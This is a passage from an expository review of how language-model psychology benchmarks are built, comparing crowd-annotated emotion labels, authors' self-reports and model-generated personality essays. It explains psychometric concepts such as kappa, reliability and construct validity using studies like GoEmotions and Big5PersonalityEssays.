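# Synthetic and Crowd-Annotated Benchmarks for Language-Model Psychology: Their Limits and the Alternatives

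## What these benchmarks ask and how they are made

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Benchmarks for language-model psychology apply this format to personality, emotion and belief. In many of them, the model reads a piece of writing and has to say what its author is like, or what someone in it feels or believes. In others, the model fills in a personality questionnaire, and researchers treat its answers as a description of the model itself.

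Researchers want to read personality from text largely for practical reasons. Questionnaires take time to administer, and a program that could estimate the same traits from an interview or a diary would be useful in health care and research. Much of the text used to test such programs is *synthetic*, meaning that a language model or a template produced it, usually to fit a label chosen beforehand. Many of the labels are *crowd labels*, judgements that paid online annotators make about a text or its author, usually combined by majority vote. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) object that earlier work relied on such data and that the results may not carry over to real settings. The strength of this objection depends on the benchmark's task and what its makers claim for it.

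### Three different tasks

Inferring a real person's traits is the task closest to ordinary personality testing. A trait is a lasting tendency, such as talkativeness or carelessness, so a correct answer has to still be true next month. The model reads something the person wrote or said, and researchers compare its estimate with an outside measure of that person.

Inferring a momentary emotion or belief concerns a single occasion. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, illustrate the difference with two emails from a student called John. In one he has been stuck for hours, is close to panic and doubts that he is up to the work. In the other he has two ideas, likes both and wants to talk them over. His personality is the same in both. Harry and colleagues treat the psychological profile visible in a text as a sum:

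profile = trait + state + error

The trait is stable across occasions, the state is specific to the person on one occasion, and the error is the inaccuracy in the measurement. A single text gives only the total of the three. A model that reads the panicky email and rates John as highly neurotic may be right about his state and wrong about his trait, and a benchmark with one text per person cannot separate the two.

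Benchmark questions about beliefs are usually based on fiction. A common test of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel, is a short story in which one character misses an event that the reader knows about. The writer decides who saw what, so the right answer follows from the plot and doesn't depend on what any real person thinks or feels.

Describing a model's own personality is a separate task, because there is no human author to check the description against. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, point out that this work assumes that models acquire a personality in training and that questionnaires designed for people also work on models. Their review found that nobody had yet verified the second assumption. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*,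 also separate measuring people from measuring models, and warn that the two need different standards of evaluation. A model that answers a questionnaire about itself consistently has not shown that it can read other people, and a high score on invented stories is weak evidence that a model can judge the traits of people who write real emails.

### From text to claim

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a phenomenon researchers care about, a task that stands in for it, a metric that turns answers into a score, and a claim the score should support. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Unlike these word problems, a question such as "How extraverted is this author?" has no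 undisputed answer, so with psychological benchmarks it is useful to look separately at the text the model reads and the label that counts as correct.

The Zhu study has all five parts. The *text* is 555 interview transcripts in which American adults talk about recent emotional and social experiences. The *label* is each speaker's own scores on a short personality questionnaire from the same session. The *task* is to predict those scores from the transcript, on a scale from 1 to 5. The *metrics* are correlation with the speakers' scores, agreement beyond chance, and stability over repeated runs. The *claim* is that current models rate personality consistently, but their ratings match people's own answers poorly.

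An invented example shows how much depends on the label. Suppose a benchmark contains this paragraph and asks whether its author is high or low in extraversion:

> I went to Dana's party on Saturday. I spent most of an hour in the kitchen talking to her brother about boilers, then walked home at ten with my phone off. It was nice to have the flat to myself.

A real woman may have written the paragraph and described herself as outgoing on a questionnaire. The label is then a *self-report* of "high", and Saturday was not a typical night for her. Alternatively, researchers could have shown the paragraph to three paid annotators who never met her. If two chose "low" and one chose "high", the crowd label is "low". Or a language model may have written the paragraph after researchers told it to write in the voice of an introvert, in which case the researchers had already assigned the label "low"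 before the text was written.

A model that answers "low" is wrong by the self-report and right by the other two labels, even though the text is the same. A good score on self-reports also means that the model agrees with how authors see themselves, while a good score on crowd labels means that it agrees with strangers' impressions, which can be quite different. On assigned labels, a good score means that the model recovered the instruction that produced the text. Psychologists call the outside measure they use to check an inference a *criterion*, and the three kinds of label are different criteria.

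### The Big Five and the BFI-10

Most personality research now uses the *Big Five*, a model that describes people by how strongly they show five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It does not sort people into types. One widely used self-report questionnaire for these traits is the 44-item Big Five Inventory. *Measuring personality in one minute or less* (Rammstedt and John, 2007) shortened it to the ten-item *BFI-10*, which has two items for each trait. Every item completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who …", and the respondent usually answers from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

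| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Item that raises the score | Item that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, inventive | has an active imagination | has few artistic interests |
| Conscientiousness | organised, careful | does a thorough job | tends to be lazy |
| Extraversion | sociable, energetic | is outgoing, sociable | is reserved |
| Agreeableness | trusting, kind | is generally trusting | tends to find fault with others |
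| Neuroticism | anxious, easily upset | gets nervous easily | is relaxed, handles stress well |

For the items in the last column, the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. If the woman at Dana's party gives herself 4 for "outgoing, sociable" and 2 for "reserved", the 2 becomes a 4 and her extraversion score is 8, on a scale from 2 to 10. Researchers who reuse such data need to check the direction of the answer scale first, because it varies between versions. *BFI-10 English Items*, from the German social-science institute GESIS, codes strong agreement as 1, and a researcher who overlooks this will score extraverts as introverts.

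The BFI-10 is a *validated questionnaire*, meaning that researchers have tested its reliability and validity on people. "Reliability" and "validity" are technical terms, as are the names of the two statistics that benchmark papers in this area report most often.

### What the numbers mean

*Pearson's r* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If four people score 4, 6, 8 and 10 on extraversion and a model predicts 3, 4, 5 and 6, r is exactly 1, although every prediction is too low. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. The highest correlation Zhu and colleagues found for any BFI-10 item was 0.27, so the model's predictions accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's answers to that item.

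*Cohen's kappa* is for categories such as "high" and "low", and it removes the agreement that luck alone would produce. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains chance agreement with coin tosses. Two raters who each toss a fair coin for every case will agree on half of them. If real raters agree on 70% of cases, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. The correction matters most when one label is common. Two raters who each say "low" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of texts, but their kappa is 0.

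*Reliability* is the consistency of a measure across repetitions, items or raters. If a person's extraversion hasn't changed, a reliable questionnaire that gives them an 8 in March should give them about an 8 in April. Carciofo, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, gave both questionnaires to the same people twice, about five weeks apart. Correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 for the 44-item form and from 0.52 to 0.87 for the 10-item form (BFI-10). The short form was consistent for some traits and samples but fairly inconsistent for others.

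The simplest way to check whether a model scores consistently is to run the same transcript again. Zhu and colleagues did so three times and computed an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between people rather than between runs. For conscientiousness it was 1.00. But consistent scores can still be inaccurate. In their main comparison of models, no model's conscientiousness scores correlated above 0.25 with the speakers' own.

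*Construct validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended trait or ability. The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl (1955). *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Further correlations help to decide between them. In their example, the test correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class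 or vocational aims, which fits anxiety but not ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn that a criterion may be no better than the test it is supposed to check. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the man straightened a desk blotter. There is no obvious reason to trust such a rating over a test score. The same caution applies to an annotator's guess from one paragraph and, to some degree, to self-reports, since people can misjudge themselves. When two supposed measures of a trait fail to correlate, the fault may lie with either measure or with the idea of the trait. A low correlation between a model's estimates and a questionnaire therefore counts against the model only to the extent that there is independent reason to trust the questionnaire. The BFI-10 has decades of research on the Big Five behind it, while a new set of crowd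 labels typically has no comparable support.

*Ecological validity* is how well the texts, people and situations in a test represent the ones researchers apply its results to. Egon Brunswik, who coined the term, gave it a narrower statistical meaning.

### How benchmark makers work in practice

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) observes that psychological tests and machine-learning benchmarks have much the same parts, but the theory of validity is far more mature for psychological tests. The paper's simple example of what benchmark makers could borrow from that theory is that if two teams independently build benchmarks for the same ability, the scores should correlate strongly.

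Bean and colleagues examined how much benchmark makers attend to these matters. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these, kept 445, and answered a standard list of questions about each.

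Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 40.7% used constructed tasks, and 28.5% used nothing else. The review's example of a constructed task is a theory-of-mind test in which models read fictional conversations and answer questions about what the speakers believe. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Language models generated at least some of the items in 31.2%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of these papers a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than noise. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers recorded only 23 comparisons with a more realistic setting, and 119 cases in which they judged the benchmark itself realistic.

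Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate on average, at 0.52 on a statistic related to Cohen's kappa. Agreement was only 0.15 on how closely a task resembles real use, the third-lowest value among the thirty questions. Both the 40.7% and the "fewer than 10%" come from that question. Experts evidently disagree about what counts as realistic, so both figures are best treated as rough estimates. The review also covers benchmarks of every kind, with reasoning and computer code among the common subjects, and gives no separate rate for tests of personality or emotion.

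Those habits matter more in psychology than in arithmetic, because an invented word problem still has a correct answer, while an invented introvert has no real personality for a label to match. A model might score 90% on a thousand paragraphs like the one about Dana's party. Before a clinic treats that score as information about its patients, it needs to know where the paragraphs came from, who labeled them, and whether the paragraphs or the labels resemble what its patients will say.

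## Crowd labels compared with what authors report

In many emotion benchmarks, strangers judge what an author felt and nobody asks the author. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a useful historical example because it describes each step of the labelling. It labels each of 58,009 English Reddit comments with one or more of 27 emotions, such as gratitude, annoyance or grief, or as "neutral".

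### How a crowd label is made

Three raters from a pool of 82, all native English speakers from India, labeled each comment. Their task was to identify the emotions the writer expressed, using a definition and a few sample texts for each emotion. They could choose several emotions, but only ones they were reasonably confident about, and "neutral" if they weren't certain of any. The comments were at most 30 words long, counting punctuation marks as words, and the raters didn't see the author's name or the forum the comment came from. If no two raters agreed on any emotion, two more people rated the comment.

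A vote then turns these answers into a label. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil et al., 2024) follows the GoEmotions approach and keeps every emotion that at least two of three raters chose. In the original GoEmotions data, at least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. So for 63% of comments, only two raters chose the best-supported label.

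In one published example, the comment "Guilty of doing this tbph" has the label "remorse". The writer may have felt remorse or may have been joking about a habit everyone in the discussion shared, and raters who see only those five words have little evidence to tell which.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

A *felt* emotion is what a person experiences, an *expressed* emotion is what their words convey, and a *perceived* emotion is what a reader takes them to be feeling. People may express something other than what they feel, and readers may misread what is expressed. Srinivasan and Chander (2019), in *Crowdsourcing in the Absence of Ground Truth*, give the example of someone who is scared but isn't in touch with the fear and expresses anger. A reader who correctly identified the anger in the words would still be wrong about what the person felt.

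Readers also see emotions that the writer didn't report. For the crowd-enVENT dataset, people described events from their lives and named the emotion they had felt. According to *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), the dataset has 6,600 descriptions, and five readers each re-labelled 1,200 of them. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives the example "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers labelled it as sadness, but the writer had felt pride. The readers had assumed the writer had no control over the situation, while the writer remembered being in charge of it.

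GoEmotions asked raters to label expressed emotion, but they could only report the emotion they perceived. Anyone who uses these labels to study how people feel is making a claim about felt emotion, which is two steps removed from what the raters recorded.

*Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (Kleinberg, 2020) distinguishes three degrees of ground truth by how closely a label is tied to the author's real state. The weakest is "pseudo ground truth", where a third person labels an existing text, such as a tweet, and the label's validity is unknown because nobody knows what the author felt. Self-reports are better. Researchers can ask people how they feel before they write, or ask them to write about a time when they felt a certain emotion, but people forget, and some give the answer they think the researcher wants. The strictest standard is an experiment in which the researcher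 randomly assigns people to an emotion and causes them to feel it.

Kleinberg ran such an experiment with 517 people online. Each watched a two-minute clip. One group saw the cheerful song "Hakuna Matata" from *The Lion King*, another saw the young lion's father die in the same film, and a third saw a documentary about magnets. They rated their emotions from 1 to 9 and then wrote at least 500 characters about how they felt at that moment. The clips affected their emotions as intended, with average happiness at 6.1 after the song, 4.8 after the documentary and 2.9 after the death scene.

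The tools of the time could only partly detect this difference in the texts. Kleinberg scored the texts with six standard lists of positive and negative words. The best list accounted for 31% of the variation in self-reported happiness and 26% of the variation in sadness. Six ready-made classifiers, trained by other researchers on film reviews, did no better. They had classified 84% to 92% of reviews correctly, but they correctly separated happy writers from sad ones only 54% to 62% of the time, which was not significantly above chance.

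A current language model would probably do better than a word list from 2020, so these figures show only how little those tools recovered, and the texts may contain more. The experiment's results are also more reliable for groups than for individuals. Happiness ratings in the song group had a standard deviation of about two points, so some people who had just watched "Hakuna Matata" weren't especially happy.

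### The argument for using crowd labels

Researchers who treat crowd labels as a record of authors' emotions rely on an argument with three premises, though they seldom write it out:

1. An author's emotion shows in the text.
2. Annotators can read it there.
3. When annotators agree, they are probably right.

If all these premises are true, a vote among strangers is a cheap substitute for asking the author. Each is true under some conditions, and those conditions matter a good deal for benchmarks.

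### Does the emotion show?

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast recordings that outside listeners had labelled, then had the models predict speakers' own ratings in two other collections. Speakers had rated *valence*, from negative to positive, and *activation*, from calm to excited. Some models used audio and others used transcripts. The researchers also tried two general-purpose language models without further training.

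Their measure was the concordance correlation coefficient, which resembles Pearson's r but also penalises predictions that are too high, too low or too bunched together. In the earlier example of four people whose extraversion a model underestimated, r was exactly 1, but the concordance would be 0.40.

Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) recorded one of the two collections, MuSE, with 28 people at the University of Michigan during final exams and again afterwards (*MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*). The speakers answered personal questions aloud and rated their own emotions after each section. The models failed almost completely to predict the speakers' own activation ratings. The main audio model reached a concordance of 0.48 with outside listeners' activation ratings but only 0.03 with the speakers' own. The models predicted the speakers'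 own valence ratings moderately well, with concordance mostly between 0.26 and 0.34.

Human listeners' ratings also matched the speakers' own poorly. Listeners' ratings, averaged over a whole monologue, had a concordance with the speakers' of 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for activation. The models were trained on listeners' ratings, and their predictions were about as far from the speakers' ratings as the listeners' were.

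Results were much better in the second collection, IEMOCAP, where the audio model reached 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence. But IEMOCAP consists of acted conversations, and its speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think this timing probably explains why speakers and observers agreed more, since someone watching a recording of herself is partly an observer.

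The topic made the largest difference. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate from 1 to 5 how personally significant each passage was to its speaker. On passages with the top rating, the same model's valence predictions had a concordance with self-reports of 0.80 in MuSE and 0.70 in IEMOCAP. At the two lowest ratings, concordance fell to about zero in MuSE and 0.25 in IEMOCAP. Topics in MuSE range from whom speakers would like as a dinner guest to an embarrassing moment in their lives.

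This is encouraging, but the same model picked out the significant passages and made the best predictions on them. People checked only a tenth of its significance ratings, looking for obvious errors. A passage that a language model rates as deeply personal may simply be one in which the speaker names the feeling. The result supports a narrower premise, that emotion shows when people talk about things that matter to them. A twelve-word Reddit comment may not be about such a thing, and GoEmotions doesn't indicate which comments are.

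### Can annotators read it?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared annotators' emotion labels with those of the people who wrote the posts. They recruited 123 American social-media users aged 18 to 59, who submitted screenshots of their own posts from the past year. For each post, the author ticked every emotion on the GoEmotions list that they believed it expressed. The researchers collected 729 posts, 44% of them text only and the rest with images.

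Six annotators then labelled each post from the same screenshot. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. The researchers gave the same task to five language models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took separate majority votes among the annotators and the models, and compared each result with the author's labels.

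The comparison favoured agreement in one respect, because authors labelled what they thought the post expressed, not what they had privately felt. Authors and annotators therefore answered nearly the same question about the same words. Even so, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions. It was highest for anger, love and sadness, and lowest for realisation, relief and approval.

The study also reports precision, the share of the annotators' labels that the author had also chosen, and recall, the share of the author's labels that the annotators also chose. F1 combines the two. These scores are macro averages, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

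| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with emotions merged into seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Annotators unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The last column gives the scores after merging similar emotions, so that calling excitement "joy" no longer counts as an error. This raises the scores, so some of the errors were near misses. But plenty of disagreement remains even when the only choices are joy, love, anger, surprise, fear, sadness and neutral.

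Authors also tended to assign more labels than the annotators who resembled them, giving four or more to 22% of the posts they considered emotional. Voting widens this gap because it removes any emotion that only one of three annotators notices. For annotators unlike the author, the median F1 per post was 0, so on at least half of the posts their vote shared no label with the author's.

Annotators whose backgrounds were similar to the author's did slightly better. Their individual F1 scores, before any voting, averaged 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the other annotators. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race produced a statistically significant change, but their median F1 stayed at 0.40.

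The models outscored people because they had higher recall. They assigned more labels per post and so found more of the author's emotions, but their average precision was no better than that of the similar annotators. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so 0.40 is a poor guide to how well current models do.

Li and colleagues then read the best and worst cases. Where everybody matched the author, the post usually stated the emotion outright, with a word like "happy" or a phrase like "thank you". Where they failed, the wording often gave few clues to the emotion. One author introduced a pet with "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and chose love, excitement and optimism. Many of the failures were Reddit posts shown without the surrounding discussion, which is also how the GoEmotions raters saw their comments. In others, the author had chosen "neutral" for a post full of emotional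 language. Annotators can identify emotions that authors state outright, so a benchmark made of such posts would be fair but easy.

### Does agreement mean accuracy?

Benchmark makers usually can't check labels against authors' own reports, so they report how well annotators agree with each other. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) allows a comparison between that agreement and annotators' agreement with authors. In this Dutch-language experiment, 179 people played customers with a complaint or question and chatted with a supposed chatbot secretly operated by a person. Participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from one conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages.

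The outside annotators agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Their average agreement with the participants was only 0.21. The annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other on gratitude (0.96), but in 56% of the cases where either an annotator or the participant used that label, only the annotator did. The annotators had probably relied on "thank you", which customers also type out of politeness. For fear, relief and admiration, by contrast, only the participant reported the emotion in more than 70% of cases.

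These customers were acting out invented scenarios and had no training in the labels, which may have lowered their agreement with the annotators. The annotators were trained, and one of them was the study's main author. Shared training can make annotators agree more with each other without making them agree more with the customers.

The number of options also affects the labels. In an experiment by Niu and colleagues, groups of annotators labelled the same Reddit comments from a list of either 11 or 30 emotions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two annotators' choices averaged 0.29 with the short list and 0.20 with the long one, partly because the short list gave them fewer ways to disagree. But annotators said the short list restricted them on 34% of comments, compared with 12% for the long list.

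Context can even make raters more accurate while lowering their agreement with each other. Jaiswal and colleagues had eight online workers rate each short clip from MuSE. Some heard clips from different speakers in random order, and others heard the clips of one monologue in sequence. The ratings from workers who heard the clips in sequence were closer to the speakers' self-reports. For recordings made after exams, the average gap was 1.67 points instead of 1.82 for activation, and 1.12 instead of 1.20 for valence. These differences were small but statistically significant. However, the workers who heard the clips in sequence agreed with each other slightly less than those who heard them in random order.

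A researcher who chose between these two sets of labels by agreement would have picked the less accurate one. Choosing by benchmark score could lead to the same mistake. A speech model that processed one clip at a time predicted the random-order valence labels with a smaller error (1.13 against 1.20), though those labels were further from what speakers had reported. For activation, the difference in error was in the opposite direction and was not significant.

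There is also good evidence in favour of crowd labels. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,902 clips in which Italian speakers performed a requested emotion and five listeners guessed which one it was. Single guesses were right 66% of the time, and the most popular guess was right for 79% of clips. Accuracy was higher when more listeners agreed. The most popular guess was right for all 1,792 clips on which the five listeners were unanimous, but less than half the time when it had only two votes, without a tie.

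Agreement among listeners is a good sign of which emotion a speaker is trying to display. Taking a majority vote cancels mistakes that differ from listener to listener, but not mistakes that everyone makes for the same reason, such as taking polite thanks for gratitude. Agreement also doesn't show that the speaker feels the emotion, since someone who performs joy on request may not feel any.

### Scoring a good reader against the crowd

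Suppose a benchmark has 100 posts, each either positive or negative, and the crowd label matches the author's own on 60 of them. A model that gives the author's own label for every post will score 60 against the crowd labels. A model that has learned to imitate the crowd, mistakes included, will score 100 and rank higher, even though it is right about only 60 authors. Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples, also rewards this imitation when the labels come from the crowd.

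If a model gets closer to what an author reported by departing from the crowd's label, a crowd-scored benchmark will count the improvement as an error. This problem isn't purely hypothetical, because the models in the study by Li and colleagues came closer to authors' reports than annotators did.

Niu and colleagues found signs of this with GPT-4. It had matched human labels no better than much smaller models trained on those labels. The team then took 990 texts, drawn from three datasets, for which GPT-4's label differed from the existing one. They showed both labels to 59 new evaluators without revealing their source. The evaluators preferred GPT-4's label in 62% of judgements overall and in 66% of those on GoEmotions. The team concluded that scoring a model against human labels tends to underestimate it.

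That conclusion needs a qualification, because the evaluators hadn't written the texts either. In ISEAR, one of the three datasets, people described occasions when they felt a particular emotion, so the labels come from the authors themselves. The evaluators still preferred GPT-4's label in 61% of judgements on that dataset. GPT-4 also chose sadness for 260 ISEAR texts labelled anger, but chose anger for only 27 labelled sadness. The preference study is good evidence that GPT-4's labels suit readers, but it doesn't show whether they are closer to what the authors felt.

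*Crowd-enVENT* is better suited to that question because it has labels from both authors and readers. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) used it to show that GPT-4 is closer to the average reader than to the author. A model like that could do well on a crowd-labelled benchmark and still misread what an author felt, for example by offering condolences to the person who was proud of the funeral.

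### When perception is the target, and when self-reports fail

Defenders of crowd labels can reply that systems often need to predict how people perceive a text. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot's replies sound cold should ask readers, because the designers' intentions don't determine how the replies sound. Li and colleagues accept third-party labels for detecting toxic language and hate speech on similar grounds. *Persona-E$^2$* (2026) reviews datasets that deliberately focus on the audience instead of the author, including collections of news stories. When annotators report how a story makes them feel, their answers are self-reports that the story's author couldn't correct.

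Giordano and colleagues call the choice of what counts as correct a question of "label authority", which they separate from reliability. The choice depends on how the labels will be used, so it can't be made from agreement statistics. An archive of recordings may need the emotion the speaker performed, while a search engine may need the one users will hear.

A majority vote is still a crude record of perception. If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the vote records only joy. In the Italian recordings, 715 clips ended in a tie, and an arbitrary rule picked the winner. When Giordano and colleagues trained models on the full split of votes, the models predicted the majority emotion about as often as before (an average recall of 0.74 against 0.73), but their probabilities were much closer to the actual split among listeners. Perceived emotion also depends on the audience. GoEmotions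 records how 82 people in India read Reddit comments, and other readers might interpret them differently.

Self-reports also have faults. Srinivasan and Chander worked with text conversations between distressed people and trained listeners. They decided against using the distressed people's own reports because people in distress often have limited insight into their emotions, many of these emotions are brief and go unnoticed, and stigma discourages honest answers. Those objections are serious in just the settings where a clinic might want such a tool. But the researchers then asked crowd workers to look beyond the text, and had no way to tell whether the workers were right.

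Some authors may also have labelled their posts carelessly. In the study by Li and colleagues, two of the researchers checked every author's labels against the post, with a senior colleague settling disputes, and flagged 9.2% as clear mismatches. They kept these in the analysis because a label that doesn't match the text may still describe what the author felt. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) goes further and uses only emotions that writers disclosed themselves as ground truth, with 251 different labels. It justifies this choice by ecological validity, which is a good reason to prefer such labels to a stranger's guess, but poor memory or a wish to look good can still distort them.

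The film-clip experiment offers some independent support for self-reports. Kleinberg assigned the clips at random, and people's ratings changed as expected, with happiness more than three points higher after the song than after the death scene. Some participants may have guessed what the researcher hoped to see, and the result covers only happiness and sadness. Crowd labels passed a comparable test in the Italian recordings, but the emotions in those recordings were performed. The author's report is therefore the better criterion for a benchmark that claims to measure what authors felt, preferably alongside a second measure of the same person.

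## Text written by models to fit a personality label

Researchers who doubt a crowd label can ask the person who wrote the text, but synthetic text has no human author to ask, because a model wrote it to fit a label that a researcher had already chosen.

### How a synthetic essay gets its label

Floroiu (2024), in *Big5PersonalityEssays*, describes a simple version of the method. The dataset has about 400 short first-person essays with Big Five labels, and making it took four steps:

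1. Floroiu chose a profile by hand, giving each of the five traits a 1 (above average) or a 0 (below average).
2. GPT-4-turbo received three labelled examples from *Essays*, an older collection of stream-of-consciousness writing by people who had also rated their own personalities.
3. The prompt told the model to play a person with the chosen profile and describe a day in that person's life.
4. The model returned the essay with its five labels, which became the answer key.

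The model wrote three essays at a time. Floroiu gave it a new example from *Essays* after every nine essays and started a new session after every sixty, so that it wouldn't repeat earlier essays. This method could easily produce the paragraph about Dana's party when the extraversion label is 0.

Floroiu checked only the labels. Each trait had about as many 1s as 0s, and the highest correlation between any two traits' labels was 0.19, which Floroiu took as support for the dataset's scientific validity. Neither figure depends on the content of the essays. Floroiu also suggested that a small surplus of agreeable profiles (55%) might reflect how people see themselves or others, but those labels came from the prompts, not from people. Floroiu did not test whether readers could find the intended traits in the essays, although the proposed uses include clinical diagnosis and recruitment.

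Generated text can also repeat wording from its prompt, which lets a scorer recognise the assigned label without inferring anything about a person. *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assigned five traits to each GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 character and asked for personal stories that did not mention those traits. A word-list check found explicit mentions in 97% of GPT-3.5's stories and 32% of GPT-4's. Less obvious borrowing is harder to remove. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues, 2025) had annotators highlight the words in generated texts that pointed to a trait, and traced 16% of the patterns to the prompts.

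### The circularity argument

The main objection to scoring models on such text is that it is circular, because the label causes the text. A real woman's account of her Saturday reflects her extraversion, but also her mood, what happened that evening and whom she is writing to. If a model is told to write the same paragraph as an introvert, that label is most of the information it has.

The second premise is that the model that writes the text and the model that scores it have learned much the same associations between words and traits, because both were trained on similar human writing. If that writing links introversion with leaving parties early, the first model will put an early exit in the story and the second will treat it as a sign of introversion, whether or not real introverts leave early. A high score therefore shows that one model can recognize the cues another wrote into the text,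 but it is not evidence that real people show those cues.

The first premise is true by construction, while the second is an empirical claim that some researchers have made true by design. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) trained its generator on PsychGenerator, a collection of posts with trait scores, then checked the generated text with a classifier trained on the same collection. The classifier reached 93.8% accuracy on held-out posts, and the researchers took its agreement with the requested traits as evidence that the generated text reflected realistic personalities. If PsychGenerator has quirks that real people lack, the generator will reproduce them and the classifier will count them as signs of the requested traits.

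One way to test the second premise is to train a classifier on model-written text and see whether it works on human text. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026) did this with six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the models wrote English tweets for ten emotions and Arabic texts for the Big Five traits. They were told not to name the emotion or trait. The scores below are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1.

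| Classifier trained on | Tested on | English emotion | Arabic personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Human text | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Human text | Model text | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Model text | Human text | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Model text | Model text | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Both | Human text | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Both | Model text | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The English results fit the circularity argument well. Models expressed emotions consistently enough for a classifier to learn their cues, but those cues helped little on human tweets. Some of the gap may instead be due to the human tweets coming from four collections, each with its own topics and labels.

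The Arabic results are more mixed. As expected, the classifier trained on model text did far better on model text than on human text. However, it also did slightly better on human text than the classifier trained on human text, which had only 1,335 training examples. The models' cues for personality must therefore have partly overlapped with real ones.

Jiang and colleagues also found that about half of the links between word categories and personality traits in the human *Essays* collection (66 of 135) appeared in GPT-4's stories. Words about anxiety were associated with neuroticism in both. Words about achievement were associated with conscientiousness in the models' stories but not in the human essays, although achievement is part of the textbook description of a conscientious person. The comparison is loose because the people wrote down passing thoughts and the models wrote stories.

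Real essays may contain much less information about personality than imitations of them. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 texts from *Essays*. They then had each model write an essay and answer a personality questionnaire for each of the 32 combinations of high and low traits. No fine-tuned model matched the requested combination in more than 2 of the 32 cases, and guessing would match 1 on average. Rajput and colleagues concluded that unguided essays lack the necessary cues. But the models were small or old, and the training may have failed.

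### A round trip through generated life stories

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) started from real people's scores instead of invented profiles. The scores came from PARSEL, a dataset from an earlier study of how people choose partners for joint tasks. Participants in that study held short recorded conversations in pairs and filled in several questionnaires, including the HEXACO-60, whose 60 items measure six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The dataset has complete scores for 290 participants, along with nine further measures of trust, social anxiety and psychopathic traits.

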